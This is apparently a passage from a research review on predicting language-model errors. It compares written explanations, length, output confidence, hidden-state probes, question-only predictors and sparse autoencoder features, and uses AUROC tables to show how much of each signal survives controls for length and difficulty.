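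In a separate experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some inputs so that past consumption looked far too low in winter and far too high in summer, then asked the readers to flag unreliable forecasts. The readers flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts without the written explanation and 15% with it. They wrongly flagged 5% of the normal forecasts without it and 1.7% with it.

Lukassen and colleagues describe this as false reassurance, and the readers with text did miss more of the corrupted forecasts. But their ability to tell corrupted forecasts from normal ones hardly changed. Without the text, the odds of flagging a corrupted forecast were about 8 times the odds of flagging a normal one, and with the text they were about 10 times, although both ratios are imprecise because the readers flagged so few normal forecasts. The text mainly made them less willing to flag anything. Researchers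 can correct a reader's threshold by asking for a graded suspicion score and setting the cut-off afterwards, which is much easier than supplying missing information. The experiment had no placebo condition, so we don't know whether an irrelevant text would have made the readers just as trusting.

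## Studies of reasoning text and internal signals in language models

Much of the research on error prediction in language models uses the models' hidden states. These are not explanations, because readers never see them, but researchers study them with the same design they use for explanations. They train a probe to predict correctness, compare it with the model's confidence, and then try to control for other variables such as length and difficulty. The results show how much of an apparently strong signal remains after those controls.

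### Length

The length of the reasoning is the easiest competing predictor to measure. Mallappa tested the confidence score from DeepConf, a method that drops low-confidence chains of reasoning before a majority vote, on 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The score's performance fell to chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length. For each token, DeepConf takes the 20 most likely candidates and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. This average is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the negative logarithms for the other 19 are then large. DeepConf scores a chain by the 2,048-token window where its confidence is lowest.

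The table shows AUROCs within problems, with 95% intervals in brackets where they bear on what is left.

| Signal | Competition problems (31 usable) | Word problems (96 usable) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter chains first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score, length removed | 0.486 (0.372 to 0.607) | 0.520 (0.463 to 0.575) |
| Token-to-token jitter in confidence, length removed | 0.554 | 0.549 (0.494 to 0.599) |

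The score depends on length partly because DeepConf takes it from the chain's least confident window. Confidence drifts slowly, so a longer chain has more chances to contain a low stretch. Mallappa tested this within single chains of at least 6,144 tokens. As the scored part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74 on competition problems and 0.40 on word problems. It fell by only about 0.15 after Mallappa shuffled each chain's tokens, which keeps the confidence values but removes the drift. Any feature defined as the worst stretch of an explanation, such as its least certain step, may also depend on length.

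Mallappa did not fit a model with both the confidence score and length. On the competition problems, the score has a rank correlation of 0.53 with shortness, and the earlier formula for normally distributed scores gives a combined AUROC of about 0.72. On that rough estimate, adding length to the confidence score raises AUROC by about 0.13, and adding the score to length raises it by almost nothing. The control subtracts a linear trend in the logarithm of length, so it would miss a curved relationship. DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models and harder problems, where length may matter less.

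*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) applied a similar control to hedging words. Eight open models answered 1,171 problems eight times each. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807 on 500 competition problems, which fell to 0.474 after residualising on length. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611, so whether any signal remains depends on the control. Hedging had a weight of −0.03 in a classifier with length among its six inputs, which supports the lower figure. The paper reports no interval for either length-controlled AUROC, and only 171 of the model's 4,000 answers were wrong.

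The same control gave an odd result on Gemma-3-12B, where the AUROC of hedging fell from 0.467 to 0.148. An AUROC of 0.148 is as informative as one of 0.852, because a user could reverse the ranking. A likely cause is confound-leakage. If many of Gemma's answers contain no hedging words, their hedging scores are tied, and subtracting a multiple of length ranks them by length, with the longest as the most reliable. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would have an AUROC of 0.107.

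The paper also argues that length is itself a valid signal. Andrea Santilli and colleagues had shown that if the marking program is biased by length, a length signal gets credit for predicting the program's mistakes. Here the marking compared final numbers or option letters exactly, so length predicted real errors. One exception was answers with no recognisable option letter, which counted as wrong and tended to be long. Length reached AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It was also the signal that transferred least well between benchmarks. In all eight models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on the 500 competition problems.

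Length is a property of the reasoning text, so a feature that predicts errors only because it correlates with length can still add information to a confidence score. Controlling for length shows whether the user could have got the same information by counting tokens.

### Output confidence

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from financial question answering. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions that require calculations from company filings. It compared a probe with three scores based on token log-probabilities and with P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the response tokens.

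Wang drew eight more answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of these confident answers were wrong. The table covers only these answers. The combination is a classifier trained on all four output scores. The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole documents.

| Model | Answers tested (wrong) | Best output score | Combination | Probe | Probe's lead over best score |
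|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |

These leads come from comparing separate predictors. Wang also made the nested comparison over all answers, confident or not, by adding the probe to the four output scores. The AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.794 for Qwen, from 0.749 to 0.792 for Llama and from 0.724 to 0.796 for Gemma. On TAT-QA, a smaller set of questions about annual reports, the gains were only 0.010 to 0.023. These baselines left out agreement among the eight samples because it takes a lot of computation. For Llama on FinQA, agreement alone reached 0.820, higher than the probe and the output scores combined.

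Several findings suggest that much of the probe's advantage comes from the question. A probe given only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, reached 0.727, 0.699 and 0.715 on the confident answers. Including the response added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and nothing measurable for Llama. A probe that Wang trained with 800 questions on a copy of Qwen with random weights reached 0.625 over all answers. The output scores in the table are no better than this, so part of the probe's lead may come from surface features of the text that a simpler program could extract.

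Requiring eight matching samples also leaves some variation in confidence. If true agreement rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answers with eight matches out of eight have an average true rate of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the probe may be picking up these differences. However, the probe's score still correlated with correctness on FinQA (0.23 to 0.38) after Wang linearly removed every confidence measure.

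The probe did best on calculation errors, where the model used the right figures but got the wrong result. Among confident answers, it separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, against 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output scores. Some of these errors should be visible in the written reasoning, but Wang did not test detectors that analyse the text. On TAT-QA, there were only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, and two of the three intervals for the probe's lead among confident answers include zero. A probe trained on one set of questions lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when tested on the other, where it usually did worse than the output scores.

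### Question difficulty

Models make more errors on hard questions, so a probe can predict errors by detecting hard questions. Kirin studied this in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe took 24,576 numbers as input for each answer.

The first test used 170 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with four answers to each. Adding the hidden states to length and confidence features raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 with an interval of 0.021 to 0.112. Kirin later found a flaw in this test. To keep the answer out of the probe's input, the program cut each text where the correct number first appeared, so the cut depended on the label the probe had to predict. The short token limit described earlier also made many unfinished answers count as wrong.

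Kirin then tested 2,000 other GSM8K problems, using only the first 96 tokens of reasoning and excluding answers that had already stated a result. The baseline now included two measures of difficulty, the length of the problem and the number of steps in the reference solution. The gain was 0.059, about the same as before, but the interval was wide (−0.039 to 0.156) because only 85 of the 1,907 test answers were wrong. The result is inconclusive and doesn't show that difficulty explains the signal.

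The results are clearer on a synthetic logic task, in which each question lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, again from answers that had not yet stated a result.

| Questions | Baseline | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 599 | Token log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
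| Second set, 1,164 | Token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, 1,164 | Log-probabilities and six question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

Adding question features cut the gain on the second set by two thirds. The last interval barely includes zero. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of breaking ties when splitting the data into folds, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. One of the six features was the correct option, which no user would have, so this baseline is stricter than a practical one.

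The difference between the last two rows also reflects a mistake in the earlier full models. Kirin had used principal components to compress the hidden states and baseline features together. Among 24,576 hidden-state values, the few baseline features kept almost no weight (0.011% in one data set), so the full model was effectively a probe on the hidden states alone. The analysis therefore appeared to compare nested models but did not. In the last row, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and then added the baseline features.

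To rule out question difficulty as the explanation, Kirin also compared two answers to the same question. On the second set of logic questions, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. The probe's figure was 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K (45% to 61%) and 57% of 102 logic pairs on a sister model (46% to 67%), so the result is clear only for one model on one kind of task.

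The comparison can't establish that the probe detects faulty reasoning, because the probe may instead detect that the model reaches a conclusion early. The wrong answer concluded before the right one in 78% of the logic pairs. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer concluded first, and 52% of the others. The hidden states may also be unnecessary, since a simple classifier that counts words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. This is encouraging for research on explanations, because the visible text separated right from wrong answers where the log-probabilities could not.

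In computer code, the probe's advantage over confidence disappeared in comparisons between attempts at the same problem. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* studied DiffuCoder-7B, a model that writes a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked draft. On 95 attempts at 19 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for the entropy of the model's token predictions. For the more conventional Qwen2.5-Coder, on 448 attempts at 56 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the program. The paper chose the best layer on the same scores it reported, which favours the probe. It treats these figures as point estimates because its resampling procedure was faulty. It did not test the probe and confidence in combination, so the probe could still improve predictions based on confidence.

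### Agreement between samples

Kirin's probe seemed useful for deciding which logic answers to accept. In a test that used the reasoning text up to the final answer line, accepting the 70% of answers that the probe scored highest gave an accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 88.4% when answers were scored using length and confidence features. That text often already stated the conclusion, but this doesn't matter to a user who decides whether to accept an answer after the model has finished.

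The baseline for the probe on the first 48 tokens was stronger. It included the number of the other three answers that agreed with each answer, the length, log-probability and entropy of every finished answer, and the question features. Adding the probe changed the AURC by −0.0004 on the second logic set (−0.0014 to 0.0005), and adding the equivalent probe on GSM8K changed it by +0.0004 (−0.0003 to 0.0010). Because the baseline combines so many features, these results don't show how much agreement accounts for these small changes.

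The probe did contain some information that agreement lacked. Among logic answers that matched every other readable answer, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77). But only 36 of those 1,855 answers (2%) were wrong, so even a fairly good ranking has few errors to remove.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested a broader combination of signals. For each of its eight models, it fitted a classifier on the 500 competition problems, combining agreement among eight samples with five other signals, including a probe, length and hedging. On the other four benchmarks, the classifier's AUROC averaged 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. The change ranged from −0.039 to +0.030, and only three models improved. These figures include the loss from moving to a new benchmark, so a classifier fitted on each benchmark separately might have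 gained more.

Agreement predicts errors less well when a model reasons at length. In all ten comparisons using the same weights, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning switched on, by a median of 0.133. The AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on the competition problems and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. Other signals may therefore add more for reasoning models.

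On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses also limit what any signal from the model's output can achieve. Suppose a model with accuracy a knows some answers and guesses the rest, with a chance rate g. It knows a share K = (a − g)/(1 − g), and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)g/a.

On a set of hard four-option science questions, 38.6% of Gemma-3-12B's usable answers were correct, so K is 18% and the limit is 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, so other signals could add at most 0.13.

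### What the question alone reveals

A small model can often predict a language model's errors from the question alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call the accuracy of such a predictor the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, and trained a classifier on the vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of factual questions.

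Faulty marking creates some of these shortcuts. For a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the answer key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Without any information about the model, a classifier can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong. Other shortcuts come from subject areas and from yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time.

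Seo and colleagues estimate what the model's internal state contributes by subtracting the AQE, the AUROC of a small encoder given the question, from the AUROC of a probe on the hidden state. On ParaRel, a set of simple facts, the probe reached 0.888 and the encoder 0.826, a difference of 0.062. The comparison is not nested because the two predictors have different inputs, and each may miss something the other detects. The encoder may also fail to recognise difficult questions, in which case the difference would include information about the question as well as the model's internal state.

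Their results also allow a comparison with a confidence baseline. The confidence score is the average probability of the most likely first tokens after the model is told to answer in one word. The harder versions of the test set use questions from new subject areas or leave out types of question that are easy to guess.

| Questions | AUROC, encoder (AQE) | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, confidence and hidden state | Gain |
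|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.692 | 0.890 | 0.197 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.761 | 0.030 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.794 | 0.073 |
| Mintaka, new subjects and fewer question types | 0.616 | 0.755 | 0.749 | −0.006 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.629 | 0.854 | 0.225 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.078 |

In each pair of rows, the gain from the hidden state fell by at least 0.07 when the shortcuts became harder to use. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, adding the hidden state on new ParaRel subjects lowered the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.708. Seo and colleagues give no intervals for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise. New subjects also require the probe to work on hidden states unlike those it was trained on, so a low gain there may mean that the probe transfers badly, even if the hidden state contains the information.

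### Features that encode both uncertainty and error

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and these features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used this tool to separate signs of uncertainty from signs of error in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They found the features on half of a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and tested them on the other half, measuring confidence by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options.

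The study labeled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain. A feature counted as a sign of uncertainty if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and as a sign of error if it was more active on confident incorrect answers than on confident correct ones. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty condition, 255 only the error condition, and 102 both.

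Features that met only the error condition predicted correctness barely better than chance. The 102 features that met both conditions predicted it best. Three of them, from a layer just past the middle of the network, had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for output entropy. Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing thousands of features, so some of the 255 may be false positives.

The method can't show whether these three features add any information to entropy. An exact copy of the entropy would also meet both conditions, because entropy still varies within the confident quarter. Patel and colleagues then replaced the quarters with halves, which leaves more variation in entropy within each group. The number of Llama features that met both conditions grew 4.6 times, as it would if features were re-encoding entropy.

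Interventions provide similar evidence. Setting 55 of the 102 features to zero cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. The model's confidence therefore depends heavily on these features, which may predict errors largely because they help produce the confidence score.

The three features were still useful for choosing which answers to accept. A classifier that used them accepted answers to 53% of the questions, and 81% of those answers were correct, compared with 62% across all questions. Patel and colleagues compared this with letting the model answer "I don't know", which gave 64% accuracy on the 91% of questions it answered. They did not test a threshold on entropy, which would probably have done about as well as the classifier.

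They did not fit a model with both entropy and the features. Under the formula for normally distributed scores, the estimated gain from combining them is 0.026 if the two signals have a correlation of 0.5 among right answers and among wrong ones, 0.005 if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if it is about 0.93.
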